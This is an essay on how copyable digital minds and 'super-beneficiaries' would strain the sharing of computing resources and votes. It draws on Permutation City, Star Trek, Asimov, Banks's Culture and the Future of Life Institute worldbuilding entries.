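Even if the humans on Jean secured every constitutional protection they wanted, they would still have to decide how much electricity 450 million robots may use. Stories about artificial minds often merge two problems that Shulman and Bostrom distinguish. In Bexley's town, the first would arise if a thousand forks each asked for an equal share of the town's computer, and the second if a single super-beneficiary in the library asked for most of it.

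A limit on copying would deal with the forks but not the mind in the library. There is no agreed way to check that mind's claim.

### A market in speed

In *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), uploaded minds must pay for the computers they run on. In the novel's 2050, the rich can survive death as "Copies", uploads that live in virtual surroundings and run at least seventeen times slower than a human brain. Of these Copies, 98 percent come from people who were very old or terminally ill, and the law does not treat them as human.

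Anyone who needs computing power can bid for it on the QIPS Exchange, named after quadrillions of instructions per second. A wealthy Copy called Thomas Riemann doesn't need to bid, because before his death he set up a foundation that owns his hardware. Two poorer Copies, Kate and Peer, live in what Peer calls the slums. Their software moves to wherever computing is cheapest, and it has just moved from Dallas to Tokyo because exchange rates changed. At best they run thirty times slower than a human, and they are currently running sixty-seven times slower.

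| Calendar time | What Thomas experiences | What Kate and Peer experience |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 months | 8 weeks |
| 6 months | 11 days | Less than 3 days |
| 30 days | 42 hours | 11 hours |

A group of South-East Asian governments buys all the computing power on the Exchange to test a plan for steering typhoons. It pays six hundred times the most that Maria, a programmer who wanted computing power for a hobby, had been willing to bid. Kate and Peer stop running for more than ten hours, while Thomas is unaffected.

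A market like this controls how much computing people use without limiting the number of minds. Suppose a computer can run 1,000 minds at full speed, and 1,000 minds, including Bexley, each spend 5 a month on it. Bexley then makes 1,000 forks. If she and her forks have only her 5 a month to share, each runs at 1/1,001 of full speed, so a second of her life takes almost seventeen minutes of real time. Everybody else still runs at full speed.

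The result changes if the government gives every instance 5 a month to spend on computing. Total spending doubles, so the price doubles too. Everyone now runs at half speed, and Bexley's lineage uses just over half of the computer. In general, if a computer can run *Q* minds at full speed and its users spend *B* in total, a lineage that spends *b* gets enough computing power to run *Qb*/*B* minds at full speed. Forking increases that amount only if the forks bring in more money, and an equal payment to every instance guarantees that they do.

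### What slow minds lose

Peer doesn't care how slowly he runs. He belongs to Solipsist Nation, a movement of Copies who ignore the outside world, and he notices the ten-hour gap only as a flat section on a graph. He suggests that manufacturers could run one moment of each Copy's life on every new group of processors before selling the rest of its time to other users. This would slow the Copies by a factor of a few billion but cost so little that they could live for free. If Peer were slowed by a factor of one billion, one second of his life would take about thirty-two years.

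He is right that a slow mind doesn't feel slow. A population that accepted his plan could also grow enormously without taking much from anyone else. But Kate thinks Copies become less safe as they become more marginal, and the table supports her. If a court gave everyone thirty days to answer an order to confiscate their computers, she would experience only eleven hours in which to find a lawyer. A slow mind would also struggle to earn the money to speed up, since few employers would wait more than a year for a week's work.

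Some Copies respond to this inequality by meeting in Slow Clubs, where everyone slows down to match the slowest person present. An hour's conversation with Peer would take Thomas sixty-seven hours of calendar time instead of seventeen. This makes them equals only while they meet, since Thomas can speed up again afterward.

Kate wants "certain minimum standards" for Copies. A guaranteed speed, like a basic income, needs a limit on how many minds can receive it. If the law guaranteed each mind at least a hundredth of full speed, the computer in Bexley's town could run at most 100,000 minds. After that, the government would have to refuse new minds, build more computers or break the guarantee.

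In the novel, even poor Copies can multiply despite high prices. Malcolm Carter, a designer building a virtual city for the richest Copies, offers to hide a second version of Kate in its code for a price she can afford. He'll add a second version of Peer for another 50 percent. The hidden versions would be disguised as small inefficiencies in the software, so they would use the city's computers without paying rent.

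What Copies owe other people is still in dispute even if they live cheaply. Thomas says that Copies no longer compete for hospital beds, and that a wealthy Copy might one day do less damage to the environment than the most ascetic living human. His visitor, Paul Durham, replies that weather control could use the same computing power to save tens of thousands of lives. Thomas answers that people can always build more computers. Durham thinks demand will grow faster than supply, and predicts that governments will eventually outlaw Copies and seize their assets. He has a reason to exaggerate, because he is selling Copies a refuge for 2 million ecus each.

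Thomas expects Copies to have full human rights in Europe by the early 2060s. At the same meeting, Durham offers to run a second version of him, but neither man asks whether that version would also be a citizen.

### Disapproval where the law sets no limit

Distaste may limit the number of Copies more than price does. Thomas can easily afford a second version of himself but doesn't want one, and he can't remember anyone raising the subject so bluntly. Peer finds the idea frightening.

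In Eclipse Phase, people generally consider it greedy and antisocial to run several instances of oneself, even where the law doesn't limit forking. The exceptions are people who can provide everything their forks need through work or who live in an unusually rich habitat. Many refugees from Earth still have no bodies and can barely afford the most basic kind, so even the wealthiest people, who pay for their forks themselves, seem insensitive to their neighbours.

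That may sound unfair to those who pay their own way, but money doesn't immediately produce more bodies. Suppose a habitat makes 100 bodies a month and 10,000 refugees are waiting. If a rich citizen buys the next ten for her forks, every refugee waits another three days. Their combined wait grows by more than eighty years, and her payment doesn't shorten it.

Custom can also allow for circumstances that a 48-hour limit doesn't. People in the game are more tolerant when a habitat administrator forks to manage a crisis, or when a remote crew forks because it has no other way to find staff. An ordinary citizen would find it harder to justify forking for company. People also criticize short-lived forks without bodies less, since these don't take a body from anyone.

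But these exceptions mostly benefit people who already have power. Eclipse Phase suggests that forking is becoming more acceptable partly because it is most useful to the social and intellectual elite. Custom also does little to restrain people who don't care what others think. If Bexley's neighbours stopped inviting her to dinner, one fork might not replace their company, but 16,383 forks could. Disapproval therefore has the least effect on the large lineages that use the most resources. It can also be cruel to the forks, who did not choose to be made and may need the neighbours' help to leave their original.

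### Minds that gain more from every share

Peer may be close to a super-beneficiary. He has edited out his need for food, sleep, company and changes of scenery. He spends his time climbing down an endless skyscraper, which is the purest joy he can imagine, and artificial memories make seven minutes there seem to stretch back forever. If pleasure is what makes a life go well, he may get more well-being from a little computing power than any human could.

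He asks for less because he is content, but asking for more wouldn't get him more. The Exchange sells computing power to the highest bidder, who may hardly benefit from it.

Stories in which a super-beneficiary's stronger claim prevails are hard to find. One is *The Greatest Good to God* (Dibble, 2019), narrated by a God who has a utilitarian conscience and a capacity for joy so great that human happiness is tiny by comparison. He compares humans to insects suffering at the hands of a cruel child and concludes that his duty is to serve himself. He sometimes helps people he pities, but only to get rid of the pity.

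Dibble's God applies his reasoning consistently, even to himself. He hopes that evolution will produce beings whose welfare matters more than his own, and he would then have to serve them. In reply to a reader, Dibble explains that this God recognizes that utilitarianism is true and acts on it, rather than deciding what is good.

But only God can judge how much he enjoys anything, and he tells humans that they could never understand the slightest change in his well-being. If the mind in the library said this to the town council, the councillors couldn't tell whether it was a super-beneficiary or a liar. God doesn't have to convince a council, because he already controls the universe. The story therefore works out the consequences of a super-beneficiary's claim without showing how a society of citizens could assess one.

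Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved every practical problem, includes a story in which a space heater is left a fortune before it can benefit from one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the world's richest man leaves everything to a foundation for the heater's benefit, because it improved his life and the people around him were ungracious. The heater has no preferences, so the trustees give it an AI. It gradually becomes superintelligent and, according to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, an international celebrity.

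The heater gets the money because a will names it, and nobody has to show that it would benefit more than a human. But the trustees' solution suggests that if courts gave resources to whoever would gain the most from them, investors would compete to build minds with ever greater capacities for pleasure and take a share of the awards. Courts could avoid this by refusing extra resources to minds built to win them, although those minds would have done nothing wrong.

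A character in the story asks whether the trustees should have let the heater refuse its new mind and remain a heater. If so, the great happiness the heater might later enjoy did not by itself oblige them to give it the new mind.

### Why such characters are hard to write

The forum post *How the Ethisizer Almost Broke Story* quotes Jon Gottschall's formula that a story needs a character, a problem and an attempt to get out of it. A super-beneficiary who has everything it wants has no problem to get out of. Similarly, the reviewer at Astral Codex Ten isn't sure he could write a story set in Bostrom's utopia about people whose lives readers would recognize as happy and meaningful.

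A super-beneficiary who still needs other people's resources has a problem, but readers will probably side with those people. A family whose heating goes off is much easier to describe than a joy that no human brain can feel, so the mind that would gain more may look like the villain. Dibble avoids this with comedy, by having God insult the reader. In Bostrom's heater story, the problem belongs to the trustees, who must decide what to do with the money, so readers can follow them without imagining the heater's happiness.

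Making the super-beneficiary and the human the same person also avoids the conflict. In *Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2010), a future being writes to a human as "one of your possible futures" and describes how good its life is, hoping that the human will choose it. The being asks for a great deal, but the human would be giving it to a later version of herself.

Readers may also overlook super-beneficiaries who are human. The online essay *Humans are utility monsters* argues that modern societies give almost no weight to animals' well-being. On that view, when a family in a novel roasts a chicken, the family's stronger claim prevails over the chicken's. The comparison isn't exact, because the family probably never weighed the chicken's interests against its own, and might sometimes have spared the chicken if it had.

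### Whether they would matter soon

Companies may have little reason to build super-beneficiaries in real life. Caviola and Saad's respondents mostly doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would matter within ten years of the first digital mind. When they estimated what share of all digital welfare such minds would account for, the most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5 percent. Some respondents thought that many small, cheap systems would be more profitable than a few very large ones. Others doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, or that it makes sense to say one mind has 1,000 times the welfare capacity of another.

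The mean was much higher, at 23.1 percent, because a minority thought these minds could be important, for example if some utilitarians built them on purpose. Respondents also noted that super-beneficiaries could account for almost none of the total or nearly all of it. A middling answer may therefore partly reflect uncertainty about which will happen.

Super-beneficiaries could account for 7.5 percent of digital minds' total welfare even if they were rare. If each had exactly 1,000 times the welfare capacity of every other digital mind, and welfare were proportional to capacity, about one digital mind in 12,000 would need to be a super-beneficiary. If one in 1,001 were, they would account for half of the total.

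### Dividing resources between groups

If super-beneficiaries arrive, many theories that judge a society only by its members' well-being will favour replacing humans with them. Suppose a society has 100 happy humans, and the resources that support one human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. Each replacement raises both total and average well-being, and after 100 replacements the society has 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't change this result, because every super-beneficiary is better off than the human it replaces.

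A theory called group prioritarianism is meant to prevent this on the basis of well-being alone. It adds up the well-being of each group, then gives less weight to further gains as the group's total rises. If *H* is the humans' total and *S* is the super-beneficiaries', the value of a society is *g*(*H*) + *g*(*S*), where *g* rises more and more slowly. Once *S* is large enough, a small gain for humans adds more value than a much larger gain for the super-beneficiaries.

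How much humans should get depends heavily on the function *g*. If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being and *g* is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1 percent. At 10,000 times the efficiency, the human share falls to 0.01 percent, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. But if *g* is the logarithm, humans get half at any level of efficiency. The theory's main idea gives little reason to prefer one function to the other, so a legislator could use it to justify almost any share they already had in mind.

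Group prioritarianism also weakens a group's claim to more resources because it has more members. As long as a group's total well-being depends only on the resources it receives, its best share stays the same however many members it has. A thousand new forks would have to divide their group's share among themselves. On Jean, though, 40,000 humans would get as much under the logarithm as 450 million robots, so each human would get 11,250 times as much as each robot. The robots could reasonably object that this protects a privileged minority.

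They could also dispute who counts as a group. If all minds form one group, the theory no longer protects humans. If every mind is its own group, each new fork brings a new claim, and copying is an advantage again. Treating each lineage as a group would remove that advantage, but that choice would still need a justification. Under the theory, creating a new group is not an improvement, but once a group exists, it has the same claim as any other. Bexley could then pass off one fork as the founder of a new lineage, which is the same trick as inventing an eighth model of Cylon.

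## Stories that never raise the question

Bexley's tricks work only if somebody can copy a mind and the copy can then ask for something. Many of the best-known stories about artificial people lack one of these conditions. The android's brain may be too complicated to duplicate, or the robot asking for rights may be the only one of its kind. Elections in these worlds stay orderly without any character asking why.

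### An android nobody can copy yet

"The Measure of a Man" is a February 1989 episode of the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Data, an android, is an officer in Starfleet, the space service of a federation of planets. According to Trekipedia's *The Measure of a Man*, Commander Bruce Maddox wants to take Data apart so that he can make duplicates for Starfleet. Data refuses and resigns because Maddox seems unsure whether he could put him back together. Maddox then obtains a ruling that Data is Starfleet's property, so his resignation has no effect, and Captain Picard defends Data at a hearing.

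The case is going badly when Picard talks to Guinan, who runs the ship's bar. Doux Reviews (2015) quotes her describing "an army of Datas, all disposable", whose welfare nobody would have to think about. Picard realizes that she means slavery. Back in court, he establishes that Data has two of the three qualities in Maddox's definition of sentience, intelligence and self-awareness, leaving only consciousness in doubt (DeCandido, 2011, in *Star Trek*). Maddox says he intends to build hundreds of androids. They would then be a race, and the question becomes how humanity will treat them.

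Picard's case therefore depends on copying, but only as a reason why Starfleet should not own Data, since ownership would let it repeat the same wrong hundreds of times. If Picard wins, the hundreds of copies might be free people with the same officer's mind, but nobody at the hearing discusses what they could do. *Taking Measure of "The Measure of a Man"* (2019), an anniversary article on the official Star Trek site, describes Picard as arguing for Data's sentience and "the accompanying freedoms and rights", but nobody lists what those are.

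The judge, Captain Louvois, rules that Data may choose for himself and, as Great Books Guy (2024) explains, leaves him free to explore what he is. The ruling doesn't settle whether a duplicate could also refuse Starfleet's orders, how many duplicates Maddox may build, or whether any of them could vote. Data then encourages Maddox to continue his work. From that point, there is only one Data mainly because Maddox doesn't know how to make another, and that limit disappears the first time he succeeds. Maddox's later attempts to recreate Data are a major part of the first season of *Star Trek: Picard* (2020).

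A few hundred androids would make no difference to an election across a whole federation. They could still control the vote in a colony of 500 people, and "hundreds" was only Maddox's first estimate. According to TV Tropes, Guinan points out how useful thousands would be to the Federation.

A later episode, "The Offspring", comes closer to the problem. Data builds an android daughter, Lal. When Picard complains that Data didn't consult him, Data replies that he hasn't seen other crew members consult the captain about having children. This is a good argument for equal treatment, and Bexley could use it to defend her first fork. If Data and each of his descendants built one android a year, there would be more than a million of them after twenty years.

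The characters argue instead about custody of Lal, Data's android daughter. According to the Tor.com episode guide *Star Trek* (2012), Admiral Haftel comes to inspect Lal but has already decided to take her away. Picard objects to separating her from her father, because androids are sentient beings with rights that he helped define. Lal goes to school, where she is too advanced for the younger children and too awkward for the older ones. Then her brain fails and she dies, and Data is the only android on the ship again.

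### One robot who wants to be a man

Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) follows a single robot, Andrew Martin, for two hundred years. Andrew carves wood so well that he earns his own money, and a court lets him buy his freedom. The judge reasons that nobody may deny freedom to anything with a mind advanced enough to understand and want it.

This principle could free millions of robots, but Andrew's manufacturer prevents this. The company considers him an embarrassment and stops building robots with minds as flexible as his. Later it builds huge central brains, each able to control up to a thousand bodies without brains. One of Andrew's friends suspects the company made this change because of him.

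The new design would make election officials' work easier, since a thousand robots would contain only one possible voter. But the company is trying to avoid another troublesome robot, and nobody in the story connects its decision with votes. If a competitor started making flexible robots again, the court's principle would apply to all of them.

Andrew also wants the law to recognize him as human. People can tolerate an immortal robot but not an immortal man, so he has surgeons alter his brain to make it fail. The World Legislature then passes a law in his favour, which in effect adds one citizen to the world, and he dies soon afterwards.

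Lawmakers could turn Andrew's bargain into a general rule that any robot can become a citizen by agreeing to die. The rule would limit how long each robot could vote, but not how many robots a factory could make. If a factory made a million a year and each lasted two hundred years, there would eventually be 200 million of them. Andrew is the only applicant, so the lawmakers never have to consider this.

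### Boredom and good manners in the Culture

Iain M. Banks wrote a series of novels about the Culture, a civilization of thirty trillion people living mostly on starships and in artificial habitats. Its citizens include humans and AIs, including drones, which are about as intelligent as humans, and Minds, which are far more intelligent and run the ships and many of the habitats. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), an essay, explains how this society works.

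Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) credits Banks with thinking unusually carefully about how technology changes politics. In the voting system he describes for the Culture, anyone can propose a referendum on anything at any time, and every citizen has one vote. On local questions, every human or machine with a reasonable claim to be affected may vote.

If Bexley moved to a Culture village of 500 people and her lineage doubled every day, it would outnumber the other villagers after nine days. Her forks would all live in the village, so they could reasonably claim that its decisions affected them. At the same rate, they would outnumber the whole Culture after forty-five days.

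Other AIs design nearly all of the new AIs in Banks's Culture and give them a desire to live, to understand and to experience things. Banks doesn't say who decides how many to make, but he does explain why each human generation is about as large as the last. By convention, each person gives birth to one child, which everyone can do because people can change sex.

If the Culture applied this convention to copying, it would work much better than a yearly limit, because only the newest member of a lineage would have a fork left. If each new member copied herself after a day, Bexley's lineage would grow by one a day and have 15 members after a fortnight instead of 16,384. But Banks mentions the convention only for human births.

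Banks does give a reason why AIs wouldn't copy themselves endlessly. Someone could build a machine that made copies of itself until they filled the universe, but he thinks any self-respecting AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring. He asks, "where is the fun in that?" The danger he has in mind is different from vote dilution. A universe of identical machines might well be boring, but a lineage might enjoy winning a vote in the village, and it would need only 501 members to do so.

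The love of experience could even encourage copying. Banks suggests that people who don't want to travel could send "an information-construct of themselves" and add its memories to their own afterwards, which is very close to forking and then merging. A Mind that wanted to see a thousand star systems could send a copy to each, and some of the copies might not want to return.

Banks also admits that the Culture's way of making AIs gives a few of them personality problems like those of its human megalomaniacs. These AIs can accept a redesign, a smaller role or a form of exile. Good taste may keep nearly everybody from copying themselves to gain votes, but in a population of trillions, one megalomaniac doing so would be enough to dilute everyone else's vote.

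The Culture has no laws to stop a citizen from forking herself to win a local vote. People who behave badly receive fewer invitations and are mocked in sarcastic articles on the network. Someone who commits murder also gets a "slap-drone", which The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes as a small sentient robot that follows the murderer everywhere to prevent another killing. A slap-drone could presumably stop someone from forking again. But if a citizen had already made 16,383 forks, and she and each fork needed a drone, the village would need 16,384 of them. Because the drones are sentient, they could reasonably claim that local decisions affect them and that they should vote too.

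Two other features probably protect the Culture better than manners do. The first is that machines such as the Minds usually carry out the results of referendums. Banks jokes that even the most arrogant ships pretend to listen to their passengers. If 512 Bexleys voted to turn the village into a ferry terminal, the Mind running the habitat might never build it. That would save the village, but only because its votes already had little power.

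People in the Culture can also leave. Before the Culture's war with a species called the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and those in the minority declared themselves neutral. A lineage of copies that took over one habitat would not automatically control the others, and the residents it outvoted could move. Banks tells this history to show how blurred the Culture's borders are and doesn't relate it to copying.

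### Prize-winning futures for 2045

Novelists can leave out anything the plot doesn't need, but entrants in a 2022 contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had less excuse for omissions. The rules on the Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page required a hopeful, plausible and consistent world in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AI with general intelligence. The 144 teams had to supply a year-by-year timeline, two short stories about daily life, and answers to a set of questions. The Institute hoped the worlds would inspire real projects.

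Mako Yass won first place with "To Light", in which people can upload their minds and live indefinitely. Every human receives an equal share of humanity's future resources. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast, Yass says he doesn't know exactly how the shares will work. He hopes that a fresh start and excellent financial advice for everyone will keep the world fair, though that may also require continuing redistribution.

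Copying makes the choice between one-time shares and continuing equal redistribution much more important. An uploaded citizen would have to divide a one-time share with her forks, but continuing redistribution would reward her for every fork she made. The Institute's summary of "To Light" mentions no rule for either case.

"Core Central" shared second place. According to the Future of Life Institute, one central AI system governs its world, which eventually moves beyond nation states. The system deals with people through humanlike "Avatars" that work as teachers, doctors and companions. CSER (2022), a Cambridge research centre involved in the entry, says the Avatars exchange information with the central system almost constantly but keep some individual personality. This would make them very hard to count as voters, though an Avatar might not care about having a vote if it is already connected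 to the government.

"Digital Nations", which won a third prize, has the clearest examples of AI persons. Its "digital persons" grow up in nurseries instead of going through training, and some later establish online nations that invite humans to join. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* interview, two of the story's three creators, Conrad Whitaker and Tracey Kamande, discuss passports, currencies and how to bring up a digital person, but neither mentions copying one or giving one a vote.

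They do discuss limits on how fast digital persons can think and upgrade themselves. Thinking too fast makes them anxious, and upgrading too quickly threatens their sense of who they are. Whitaker explains that the team wanted to reduce the risk of a runaway explosion in computing power. These limits would not prevent vote dilution, because a thousand digital persons could all think at a comfortable speed, never upgrade themselves, and still cast a thousand votes.

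The nurseries would slow population growth if every digital person had to start as an infant, but it is unclear from the interview whether anyone could copy an adult. Digital persons run on an unfamiliar type of computer, which might make copying difficult. Whitaker presents this hardware as something the story needed to explain how AI could become more like a person than today's systems are.

Founding online nations is another way to gain votes. In this world, the United Nations recognizes Tonga as a digital nation after rising seas force most of its people to leave, and other online communities then seek recognition too. Whitaker guesses that there might eventually be about as many digital nations as countries. Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, so 200 digital nations with seats would outvote today's 193 members. A digital person who wanted more influence there could found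 more nations instead of copying herself.

Some entrants thought hard about how to make collective decisions. Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* describes his own entry, in which governments use prediction markets and liquid democracy, a system that lets voters delegate their votes. Another finalist chose its government by lot. In Wagner's summary, AI helps governments with research and analysis, but he doesn't discuss whether it should have a vote.

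The Institute now supports a much simpler rule. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a forum post, quotes a declaration that AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood" and that nobody should design them to deserve it. If everyone obeyed, no AI could flood an electorate. But the post suggests that the likely motive is to stop companies from blaming their AI systems for harm, so the ban may have nothing to do with how many AIs could vote. It also might not cover the uploaded humans in "To Light", since they began as people.

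### The case for leaving it out

Writers have good reasons to stop at recognition. Louvois has to decide whether Starfleet may take one officer apart. Drafting an electoral law at that hearing would exceed her authority and make the episode much duller. Recognition also has to come first, since nobody needs to decide how many votes a thousand Datas should have if Data is only a machine.

Bringing up the number of android voters too early could also be unfair to Data, who has made no copies and wants none. If Maddox had warned the court that android voters might one day outnumber humans, he would have been asking Louvois to deny one person's rights because of what other people might do with theirs. A writer who wants viewers to see Data as a person might reasonably leave that argument out.

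A fictional world may also have laws that nobody mentions. Viewers of a film about a marriage don't assume there is no inheritance tax just because the film never explains it. The Federation could have a strict quota on androids, and the Minds could have a firm agreement about copying that Banks never had a reason to describe.

This defence works best for Asimov, whose story stays close to one robot's life. It is weaker for "The Measure of a Man", because Picard himself brings up the prospect of hundreds of enslaved androids, and if their number matters then, it should also matter when they are free. An unmentioned quota would also have to fit "The Offspring", in which Data builds Lal without asking anyone and Picard complains but cites no law against it.

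Banks's essay describes how the Culture votes rather than telling a story, and he had already thought about machines that copy themselves, so he could have connected the two in a sentence. But he begins by reminding readers that the Culture doesn't exist, and nobody should treat his notes as a constitution. The contest entrants have the weakest excuse for not raising the question, because the Institute asked them for plausible worlds that could guide real decisions. Still, each written answer had to be under 250 words, and they had to invent twenty-four years of history.

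### Humanlike lives on purpose

Schwitzgebel suggests a Policy of Humanlike Design to address problems such as Robo-Elon's million duplicates. The policy would give AI persons the kind of reproductive lives that many fictional ones already have. Data has one body and one career, and he raises a daughter who struggles at school. Andrew grows old and dies. The digital persons of "Digital Nations" have childhoods. Existing institutions can cope with characters like these, at least in small numbers.

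The policy could have an enormous effect. If the thousand digital citizens in the country with the basic income had increased by 1 percent a year, there would have been about 1,200 after eighteen years instead of 262 million.

Fictional AIs with humanlike personalities often seem to reproduce in humanlike ways too. Schwitzgebel separates personality from reproduction in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagining two AI neighbours, Shriya and Alaleh, who have ordinary human emotions, think as much like humans as possible, and have expensive backups made every year. In *New in Draft*, Shriya buys a new robot body before her old one wears out and immediately installs a backup in it. One Shriya then goes to work as a scientist while the other stays at home with the baby. Either would be as likeable a television character as Data, and viewers who saw only one might never think to ask about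 the other.

Someone would have to build humanlike limits into Shriya, and she would lose a lot. Without backups, an accident could kill her permanently. She would also have to consult friends about hard decisions instead of copies of herself. In an example Schwitzgebel takes from Robin Hanson, a person who can't decide whether to marry someone makes a thousand duplicates to think it over. If nine hundred reach the same conclusion, the original would probably have reached it too, given enough time.

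She might also resent the people who designed her. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, argue that an AI that deserves the same moral consideration as a human should have self-respect, and they propose a policy to protect its freedom. Such an AI could still accept limits on reproduction, as humans accept the limits of their bodies. But unlike the nine months of human pregnancy, Shriya's wait was set by engineers whose names she could look up.

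The policy also works only if nearly every AI developer follows it. Suppose a country has a million humanlike AI citizens, whose numbers grow by 1 percent a year, and one company secretly makes a mind that can copy itself. If that mind and all its forks copy themselves once a year, they will outnumber the humanlike citizens in the twenty-first year.

Schwitzgebel doubts that society will have well-considered rules for all these possibilities before it makes serious mistakes. A writer could add such a rule to "The Measure of a Man" with a few lines of dialogue. Louvois could let Maddox build new androids only one at a time and as children, as Data later builds Lal, and explain that Starfleet could otherwise manufacture a voting majority in any colony.
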